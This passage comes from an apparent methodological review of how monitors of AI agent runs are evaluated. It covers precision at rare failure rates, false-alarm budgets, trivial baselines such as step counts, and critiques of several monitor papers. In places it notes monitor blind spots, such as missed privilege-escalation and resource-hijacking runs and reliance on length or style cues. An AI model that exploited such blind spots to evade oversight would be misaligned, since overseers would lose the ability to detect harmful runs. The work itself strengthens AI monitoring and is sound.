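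The early intervention rate can also mislead on its own. A monitor that promptly catches only one harmful run in a hundred scores 1.0. Tokens saved, another of the benchmark's measures, has a similar weakness. It is the share of the agent's output after the violation that an alarm could have stopped. It leaves out missed runs and premature alarms, so the pattern monitor scores 79%.

Refusing credit for early alarms makes sense in StepShield, where the steps before the violation are supposed to be harmless. In other settings, an early alarm may be a correct prediction, since an agent that keeps repeating a search, for example, may be heading for failure well before its decisive mistake. The same-step comparison described for run length can show whether early alarms are more common in runs that later fail.

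### Why AUROC hides rare failures

As the first section showed, precision falls when failures become rarer, while AUROC stays the same. Bayes' rule gives the size of the fall. Suppose a share π of runs fail and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of *f*. Correct alarms then make up recall × π of all runs, and false alarms *f* × (1 − π), which gives:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + *f* × (1 − π))

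The SILENT-Bench precision figures in the first section follow from this formula. They are for a detector that combines the agent's internal activations with tool errors and a text score. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 63.2% of failures in 165 runs.

- If 5% of runs fail, precision is 0.0316 / (0.0316 + 0.095) = 0.25.
- If 1% fail, precision is 0.0063 / (0.0063 + 0.099) = 0.06.

The activation monitor alone caught 55.6% of failures at the same false-alarm rate, which gives precisions of 0.23 and 0.05. But the combined detector's precision was 0.98 in the test data, because 144 of the 165 runs had failed.

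By the same formula, half of the alarms are correct when the false-alarm rate *f* equals recall × π / (1 − π). If 1% of runs fail and recall is 63.2%, *f* must be 0.64%. A developer would need about 160 healthy runs to expect one false alarm at that rate, and this dataset had only 21. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would also lower recall. When Naagarajan and Streif cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, recall fell only to 57.6%, and precision rose to 0.38 at a 5% failure rate and 0.10 at 1%.

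The area under the precision–recall curve reflects how rare failures are, but only in the test set, so evaluators need to recalculate precision for the failure rate they expect in use.

Differences between test sets can matter more than the failure rate. Felicia and colleagues estimate that 60% of their judge's alarms would be correct if 8.1% of runs were harmful. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge's recall was 0.62 and its false-alarm rate was 36.4%, which implies that only 13% of its alarms would be correct at the same 8.1% rate. The judge raised more false alarms on that set than the pattern monitor, whose false-alarm rate was 18.6%, but far fewer on the held-out runs. Felicia and colleagues trust the held-out result more because they had developed the patterns on templates from the larger set. That explains why the patterns looked better there, but not which figures are closer to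 the judge's performance on real agents.

### A metric for each decision

An operator may use the same anomaly score to choose runs for review, to stop a run in progress, or to find the step that went wrong. Each use needs its own metric and trivial baseline.

| Decision | Metric | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs should a person read? | Precision among the top *k* runs | The *k* longest runs |
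| Should the program stop this run now? | Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget, with lead time | A running count of steps or tokens |
| Which step should a developer inspect? | Accuracy in naming the step | A fixed position in the run |

When people review runs, *k* is the number they have time to read. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 runs failed, and reviewers can read 50. Monitor A puts 30 of the failures at the top and ranks everything else at random. Monitor B spreads all 100 failures evenly through the top 70% of runs. Both have an AUROC of 0.65, but reviewers who read the top 50 would find about 30 failures with Monitor A and about one with Monitor B.

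When a monitor can stop runs, its false-alarm budget should apply to whole runs. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps, independently of each other, would interrupt 18% of healthy 20-step runs. Comparing monitors at the same budget, as Kumar and colleagues did for CURA, prevents one from catching more failures simply by raising more alarms. The right budget depends on the benefit of a correct stop and the harm of a wrong one. At a precision of 0.06, a monitor makes about 16 wrong interruptions for each correct one, so stopping runs is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct stop is at least 16 times the harm of a wrong one.

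Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the harm, or to the end of the run if the aim is to save computing time. Averaging it over detected failures can make a monitor look better than it is if it catches only a few easy cases. A more informative metric is the share of all failures the monitor catches at least *m* steps ahead, where *m* reflects how quickly someone can respond. In StepShield, the monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, so an alarm at the violating step is still in time. If a monitor reads the action only after the tool has run, the same alarm comes too late to prevent an irreversible deletion.

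When the task is to locate a step, positional lift already corrects for a fixed guess if the method and the positional rule get the same tolerance for near misses.

### How to compare monitors fairly

A learned monitor and its baseline should have access to the same recorded data. Otherwise, a monitor that uses internal activations may beat a text-based baseline just because activations contain more information. Comparing the monitor with a simple distance score on the same activations would show what the learned part adds.

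Methods being compared should also get equal treatment in calibration. Naagarajan and Streif compared their distance score with a classifier trained on the same activations using success and failure labels. They concluded that the classifier was worse because its AUROC was 0.793 and the distance score's was 0.842. But they tested the classifier only on runs it had not trained on, while the distance score's reference included the successful runs it was scoring. When they left each successful run out of the reference used to score it, the distance score's AUROC fell to 0.781, slightly below the classifier's.

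The quality of the calibration data also matters, since an operator may mistake some failures for successes. Naagarajan and Streif mixed in enough failed runs to make up 30% of the reference set. The activation monitor's AUROC barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, but the text score's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. A comparison using only clean data would have favoured the text score.

Developers should also put as much effort into tuning the baseline as the learned monitor. If they try 40 settings for the monitor, they should try different cutoffs and ways of counting length for the baseline. They should choose the settings for both on runs that are not in the final test.

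Thresholds and other choices need to be fixed before the test. For one set of benchmarks, Berghaus, like Sarfraz and colleagues, reports threshold-based metrics at whichever threshold gives each method its best score. An operator can't choose thresholds that way. Naagarajan and Streif decided before testing to score each run by its most unusual step, and they kept that rule when it hurt their results. On mathematics problems solved by a Mistral model, their monitor scored 0.631, compared with 0.669 for the text score. Using the last step instead would have produced a tie.

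Two monitors tested on the same runs need a paired comparison. In a paired bootstrap, the evaluator repeatedly resamples the runs, scores both monitors on each resample, and records the difference. If several runs share a task, the evaluator should resample whole tasks, because attempts at the same task are not independent.

Comparing two monitors on the same runs removes the noise from runs that are easy or hard for both, but the evidence is still weak when there are few runs that only one monitor gets right. On the 58 hand-crafted runs of Who&When, a text-based method named the right step in 17.2% of cases and the always-last rule in 12.1%. Their separate confidence intervals overlapped widely. Only three runs separated the two, and the text-based method was right on all three. A paired bootstrap gave a one-sided p-value of 0.044. An exact test, which is safer with so few disagreements,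 gave 0.125, the probability of three heads in three coin flips.

Finally, evaluations should report results by task type. The StepShield constraint monitor had an overall recall of 24% but caught no cases of privilege escalation (an agent giving itself unauthorised access) or resource hijacking. The judge's early intervention rate was 1.00 for three kinds of violation and 0.72 for privilege escalation. These figures are rough, with about 18 harmful runs per category, but they matter to an operator worried about unauthorised access.

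### Whether one metric can suit every deployment

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that the right metric depends on the task. They sort more than twenty metrics by purpose, such as rewarding early alarms, tolerating imprecise labels or limiting the cost of human checks. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* also argues that existing metrics capture only some aspects of detection.

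A claim to have the best detector can also depend on the choice of metric. In Lyu's experiments, different metrics ranked the six real detectors in broadly similar orders, but the top detector changed with the metric on 63% of series, even among the metrics that Lyu recommends. This figure is rough because it comes from only six detectors.

The objection is right, but some metrics are still better than others. Yang and colleagues also found that metrics differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they separate real detectors from random guesses. A developer can choose the metric that fits the decision, announce it before testing, and report what a random program and the best trivial rule score on it. In the example at the start of this section, even the point-adjusted F1 would have done little harm if the real detector's 0.67 had been reported alongside the 0.65 for random flags.

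## What published evaluations of agent monitors compare against

Many papers on agent monitors leave out the simple baselines that a fair comparison needs. SILENT-Bench and CURA do report how well step count detects failures, and Dubey's study and *PrefixGuard* include monitors without memory. Other papers often compare mainly against a prompted language model.

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range, although they are not a random sample. *Trajectory Guard* checks whether an agent's plan fits its task. *TrajAD* looks for the first faulty step in a run, and *TraceAegis* checks tool calls against rules learned from normal runs. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines about 15 measures of performance, safety, trust and cost into one monitor. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for unreliable behaviour,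 including in runs that succeed. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model only on successful runs and uses it to locate the steps that contributed to a failure.

| Paper | Runs | Abnormal cases | Share abnormal in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trajectory Guard* | Plans from two public tool-use datasets | GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps | 46% | F1 0.92 |
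| *TrajAD* | Expert runs on 13 tasks | A language model continued each run from a planted error | 50% | Macro-F1 0.82 |
| *TraceAegis* | Simulated clinic and procurement agents | Improper requests, malicious tool results, wrong mappings | About 50% | F1 up to 0.97 (clinic) and 0.94 (procurement) |
| Shukla | Simulated streams of metrics | Injected drift, safety violations, drops in trust, cost spikes | Not given | 5.6-second delay with 0.9% false alarms |
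| Liu and colleagues | Real runs by agents built on six models | Natural; a language model labelled them | 15% | F1 0.73 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Real runs by one agent | Natural; the researchers labelled the steps | About 21% of steps | F1 0.44 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal runs. The next table lists what each paper compared its monitor with.

| Paper | Prompted or learned competitors | Simple baselines | Train/test split |
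|---|---|---|---|
| *Trajectory Guard* | Four language-model judges, three outlier detectors | None | Test plans set aside before training |
| *TrajAD* | Four prompted models | None | A tenth of the runs from each task for testing |
| *TraceAegis* | Five prompted models | None | Not described |
| Shukla | Three standard detectors, without figures | Fixed thresholds, moving average, Mahalanobis distance | Ten simulations with different random seeds |
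| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and other prompted models | A count of risky events, on 233 runs | A tenth of the runs for testing, balanced by model and task |
| Yeh and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, two outlier detectors | Random step, first step | Successful runs for training, failed runs for testing |

None of the six evaluations reports step count, token count, persistence, a nearest-neighbour score or exact lookup as a baseline, and none describes a check for duplicate runs.

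Readers can calculate one missing baseline, the F1 of a program that flags every case, from the share π of test cases that are abnormal. The program has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). On *Trajectory Guard*'s test, its F1 is 0.63. Two of the paper's three outlier detectors scored lower (0.55 and 0.53), so outperforming them is weak evidence for the new monitor.

The scores in *TraceAegis* imply a test with about equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, where flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.67. Three of the five prompted models scored below that on the procurement task. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.35. An operator might well prefer this model to a program that flags every run, so F1 is a poor guide to usefulness here. On Liu and colleagues' test, flagging every run gives an F1 of only 0.26, and every detector in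 their main comparison beats it.

### Two papers with simple comparators

Shukla's monitor converts each metric to its distance from a recent average and groups the metrics into five scores. It raises an alarm when one score is too far from its moving average, or when the Mahalanobis distance of all five is too large. Shukla compared the monitor with each half of this rule alone and with fixed limits on each metric. The results are for simulated agents that drift from their goal.

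| Method | Delay before alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Moving average only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| Both combined | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

These rows show what the combination adds to its parts, but the false-alarm rates are puzzling. With the same thresholds, a monitor that alarms when either of two tests fires should raise at least as many false alarms as each test alone. Shukla's combination raised fewer than a third as many. Either the thresholds differed between rows or the rate includes only some of the alarms, and Shukla does not explain which.

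Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a workplace assistant in real use, and two people labelled the anomalies with good agreement. The paper gives no separate scores for these events, so its figures are evidence about simulated streams.

Yeh and colleagues represent each step by the internal activations of a language model, Qwen3.5-27B. They fit a neural network to the path these activations follow in successful runs, then score each step of a failed run by its distance from the expected path. Two of the methods they compare against, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest, score each step separately, so the comparison tests whether modelling the sequence helps.

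| Method | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model, threshold from successful runs | 0.435 | 0.629 |
| Sequence model, three highest-scoring steps | 0.420 | 0.629 |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| One-class SVM | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| Random step | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o | 0.212 | 0.509 |
| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 0.515 |
| First step | 0.116 | 0.469 |

The 20-point F1 gain in the abstract is the lead over the prompted models. The lead over the two memoryless detectors is only about 2 points, on 88 failed runs. Most of the advantage over GPT-5 therefore comes from outlier detection on activations, and the sequence model adds little.

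The random-step and first-step rules name one step per run, while the sequence model can name three. An average failed run has about seven steps, of which one or two are faulty. Naming three steps at random would give an F1 of about 0.3, which is closer to the learned methods' scores but still well below them.

More guesses make a larger difference on Who&When, where Yeh and colleagues tested the same model without retraining. Its F1 was 0.225 with three guesses and 0.211 with the threshold, compared with 0.152 for GPT-5 and 0.115 for the first-step rule. A rule that always names the first two steps would find about 53 of the 184 errors, counting only those in the generated-team runs, for an F1 of at least 0.19. We chose those two positions after seeing the labels, which favors the rule, but the result still suggests that position could account for much of the model's lead over GPT-5. The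 model's AUROC of 0.758 on this benchmark should also be compared with a positional baseline, such as a score that ranks earlier steps higher.

### Inserted steps make runs longer

*Trajectory Guard* is a small recurrent network trained on 5,752 good plans. It learns to reconstruct a plan from a compressed summary and to match each plan with its task. To create abnormal cases, the developer gave GPT-5 good plans that the network had not seen and told it to insert one to three steps that were plausible in form but wrong in context. In the published examples, a telecom plan grows from four steps to six and a music plan from two to four. If GPT-5 only added steps, as instructed, every abnormal plan is longer than its original.

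The value of this cue depends on how much good plans vary in length. If their lengths are spread evenly from 2 to 6 steps, and GPT-5 adds one, two or three steps equally often, ranking plans by length gives an AUROC of 0.81. If the lengths are spread evenly from 2 to 21 steps, the AUROC falls to 0.59. The paper does not report the distribution of lengths, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to its data.

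The monitor had an F1 of 0.96 on plans of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 on plans of 11 or more, where it wrongly flagged more of the good plans. The developer attributes this to the network's summary, which holds only 128 numbers and loses detail when plans are long. A monitor that partly tracks length would also wrongly flag more good plans when they are long. But one to three extra steps change a long plan relatively little, so an F1 of 0.87 on long plans suggests that the monitor uses more than length. We would need the share of abnormal plans in each group to be confident of this.

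GPT-5's wording may also have made its added steps easier to detect. Its additions to the music plan include calls named CloseMusicApp and OpenPodcasts. If names like these never occur in the training plans, exact lookup would flag them. GPT-5 was prompted to add steps from the same domain, which should reduce obvious mismatches, but the paper doesn't report any check of whether the added names occur in the training plans.

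Some evidence suggests that the monitor compares plans with tasks, which a step counter can't do because it has no access to the task description. The monitor's F1 was 0.82 when trained only to match plans to tasks, 0.75 when trained only on reconstruction, and 0.92 when trained on both. However, the network's summary of a plan could also encode the plan's length, so these results don't show how much the plan's meaning contributed.

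The developer acknowledges that testing on GPT-5's anomalies risks circularity and adds two outside datasets. The monitor caught 86% of 3,802 attacked or faulty runs in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of the 184 failures in Who&When. Neither test includes normal runs, so a program that flags everything would score 100%. The monitor's false-alarm rate was about 5% on good plans from its own two datasets, but it may be different on the outside data. Who&When contains multi-agent logs that average 20 steps, and a network trained on short plans might flag even a successful log of that kind. Testing the monitor on successful runs from the same systems would measure its false-alarm rate there.

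### A language model finishes the faulty runs

*TrajAD* started with 34,436 expert runs covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. It altered one step in each run and had a language model write the remaining steps to follow from the error. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. Simple rules could check for several of the planted faults.

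| Planted fault | How the developers made it | Simple rule that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency | Insert a loop, such as A, B, A, or a detour | Look for repeated steps |
| Needless continuation | Put a "Task Completed" signal in a tool result and tell the agent to ignore it | Look for steps after that signal |
| Failure to refuse | Remove a necessary tool or add conflicting limits | Look for calls to missing tools |
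| Wrong reasoning or action | Change a thought, a tool or its parameters | Look for error messages, if the call fails |

The example of success in *TrajAD* is a run in which the agent repeats a cleaning action. The paper's monitor caught the repetition, but an untrained model missed it. A search for identical steps would also catch it, though it might flag runs that repeat an action for good reason.

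No single rule in this table would match *TrajAD*. Inefficient runs make up about a third of the faulty ones. A repetition rule that caught every inefficient run, with no false alarms, would have a macro-F1 of only 0.62, compared with 0.70 for the best prompted model and 0.82 for *TrajAD*.

The change of writer is a broader concern because it could affect all the fault types. The normal runs come from the original dataset, while a language model wrote the endings of the faulty ones. If its style differs from that of the original runs, a detector could recognise the writer without finding the error. Xu and Gao found a comparable cue in the ALFAgent runs, where written reasoning stopped after the planted error. *TrajAD* reports a human review of 500 cases, in which reviewers agreed with 96.2% of the fault types and 94.5% of the faulty steps. This supports the labels but doesn't test whether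 a detector could infer them from the style.

The developers also trained a version without the simulated physical tasks and tested it on them. Its macro-F1 was 0.831, close to the 0.838 of the version trained on all five domains and well above the 0.709 of the untrained model. They conclude that skill at checking runs transfers between domains. But a cue left by the writer of the faulty runs would also transfer, because the same procedure produced those runs in every domain.

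The transfer test does rule out one other explanation, that the model exploited pairs split between the training and test sets. In the main experiment, a random tenth of the runs went into the test set, and the paper does not mention keeping the two members of a pair together. If they were not kept together, about nine in ten test runs would have a partner with the opposite label in the training data. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier would then often be wrong, but a more flexible model might learn to exploit the difference between partners. In the transfer test, neither member of any test pair was in the training data, and detection was just as good.

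Position may also help with locating the error. The developers deliberately placed most errors in the middle of runs, which makes the step number easier to guess. In their preliminary tests, models named the right step about 71.5% of the time, often by guessing its number without identifying what was wrong. They then adopted a stricter metric that also requires the model's description of the error to resemble the reference text. *TrajAD* scored 54% on it and the best prompted model scored 9%. If the reference text is simply the faulty step, a rule that always names the middle step could copy that step's text and meet the second condition whenever it meets the first, so it would still be an informative comparison.

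### Cues in simulated offices and real runs

*TraceAegis* reports the average number of tool calls in each kind of run, although it does not use them as a baseline.

| Agent | Normal | Unseen sequence | Familiar sequence, wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4.67 | 3.41 | 6.63 |
| Procurement | 9.00 | 7.29 | 10.19 |

One kind of abnormal run is shorter than normal and the other is longer, so a rule that flags only the longest runs would do poorly. A rule that flags runs far from the usual length might work well, but that depends on how much normal runs vary in length, which can't be determined from the averages.

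Under the definitions in the *TraceAegis* paper, a lookup of whole sequences would catch all of the unseen sequences and miss all of the familiar ones, for an F1 of at most 0.67. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, *TraceAegis* caught 148 of the 150 familiar-sequence cases in the clinic and 130 of 150 in procurement, so it does more than look up sequences.

A more specific lookup could be a stronger baseline. In a typical case of wrong content in the clinic, the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The triage tool accepts only symptoms from a fixed list, so a developer could record every symptom-department pair in the normal runs and flag new pairs. The rules in *TraceAegis* resemble this table, except that a language model summarises them and recognises similar symptoms. Comparing its score with the lookup's would therefore show how much the language model adds.

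Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *TrajAD*, used 31,264 real runs instead of planting faults. Their main result depends on labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which classified runs as normal or as one of five kinds of anomaly. They trained Gemma 3 12B on these labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.729, compared with 0.426 for GPT-5.4. Both models caught 81% of the anomalies, but GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of all runs and Gemma flagged 18%.

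GPT-5.4 had received only brief instructions. Adding the full definitions of the anomalies to its prompt raised its F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 on 300 runs with human labels. The trained Gemma model scored 0.583 on the same runs, with a 95% interval from 0.441 to 0.712. These runs include only 25 anomalies, so the estimates are rough, but much of the original gap apparently arose because GPT-5.4's prompt lacked the labelling rules.

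The same paper contains something close to a trivial baseline, a risk score that Liu and colleagues used to choose runs for annotation. The score is based on weighted counts of events such as errors, expressions of uncertainty and writes to outside files. On 233 labelled runs, it had an AUROC of 0.756, or 0.719 with all weights equal. Longer runs have more opportunities for such events, so the score may partly reflect length. Liu and colleagues also selected the runs evenly across risk levels and used those levels in the first stage of annotation, so the AUROC doesn't show how the score would perform on ordinary runs with independent labels.

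Another useful comparison would be lookup by task, which scores a test run by the share of training runs on the same task that have an anomaly label. Agents built on all six models attempted the same pool of tasks, and the split assigned individual runs to training or testing, so most test tasks probably also appear in the training data, attempted by another agent. When Liu and colleagues excluded one of the six models from training, F1 on its runs fell only from 0.793 to 0.767. This shows that the monitor transfers to a new agent, but the tasks were still familiar from training.

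### Reasons for leaving simple baselines out

When an evaluation omits a simple baseline, readers can't tell what produced the monitor's score. The omission isn't evidence that the baseline would have won. Simple rules lost in both papers that tested several of them, though by a small margin in the case of the memoryless detectors.

Detecting some faults also requires judging meaning. Two clinic runs can use the same tools in the same order, with the same number of steps, and differ only in whether the department suits the symptom. *OpenClawBench* includes an anomaly in which a strong conclusion is drawn from weak evidence, which can't be defined by counting steps. Language models can at least read the content, so they are a reasonable comparison for monitors of such faults.

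Several of the papers also aim at more than detection. *TrajAD* locates the faulty step, and *TraceAegis* produces human-readable rules. *Trajectory Guard* takes 32 milliseconds per plan, while the prompted judges take more than half a second. If accuracy is similar, that speed is a practical advantage, whatever cues the monitor uses.

These are good reasons to build the monitors. However, a benchmark meant to test meaning can still contain cues in length or wording, and a fast neural network needs to be compared with a step counter, which is faster.

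### The missing rows and their cost

A few additional rows would answer most of these questions. The costs below are estimates for someone who already has the data.

| Additional row | Most useful for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | Every paper that reports F1 | Arithmetic on the published counts |
| Step count, token count and distance from usual length | *Trajectory Guard*, *TrajAD*, *TraceAegis*, *OpenClawBench* | Seconds on a laptop |
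| Lookup of new tools, new pairs and repeated steps | The same four | Seconds to minutes |
| Word-frequency classifier and nearest neighbour, with the monitor's own training data | The same four | Minutes |
| Best fixed positions, with as many guesses as the monitor | *TrajAD*, Yeh and colleagues | Seconds |
| Size of the last change | Shukla | Seconds |

None of these rows requires a graphics processor or a paid call to a language model. The nearest-neighbour comparison takes the most computation. For *TrajAD*, it would compare about 6,300 test runs with 57,000 training runs, or roughly 360 million pairs, which is manageable with word-frequency vectors.

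The two papers with inserted errors need one further control, which does require a language model. For *TrajAD*, the developers could cut normal runs at a random step and have the same model finish them correctly. Five hundred of these runs would take about 1.5% as many completions as the original dataset and would measure the false-alarm rate to within about 4 percentage points. For *Trajectory Guard*, GPT-5 could replace steps instead of adding them, to keep the length fixed. It could also rewrite good plans without introducing errors. If a monitor flags the harmless rewrites much more often than the originals, it is responding to the way the test cases were made.
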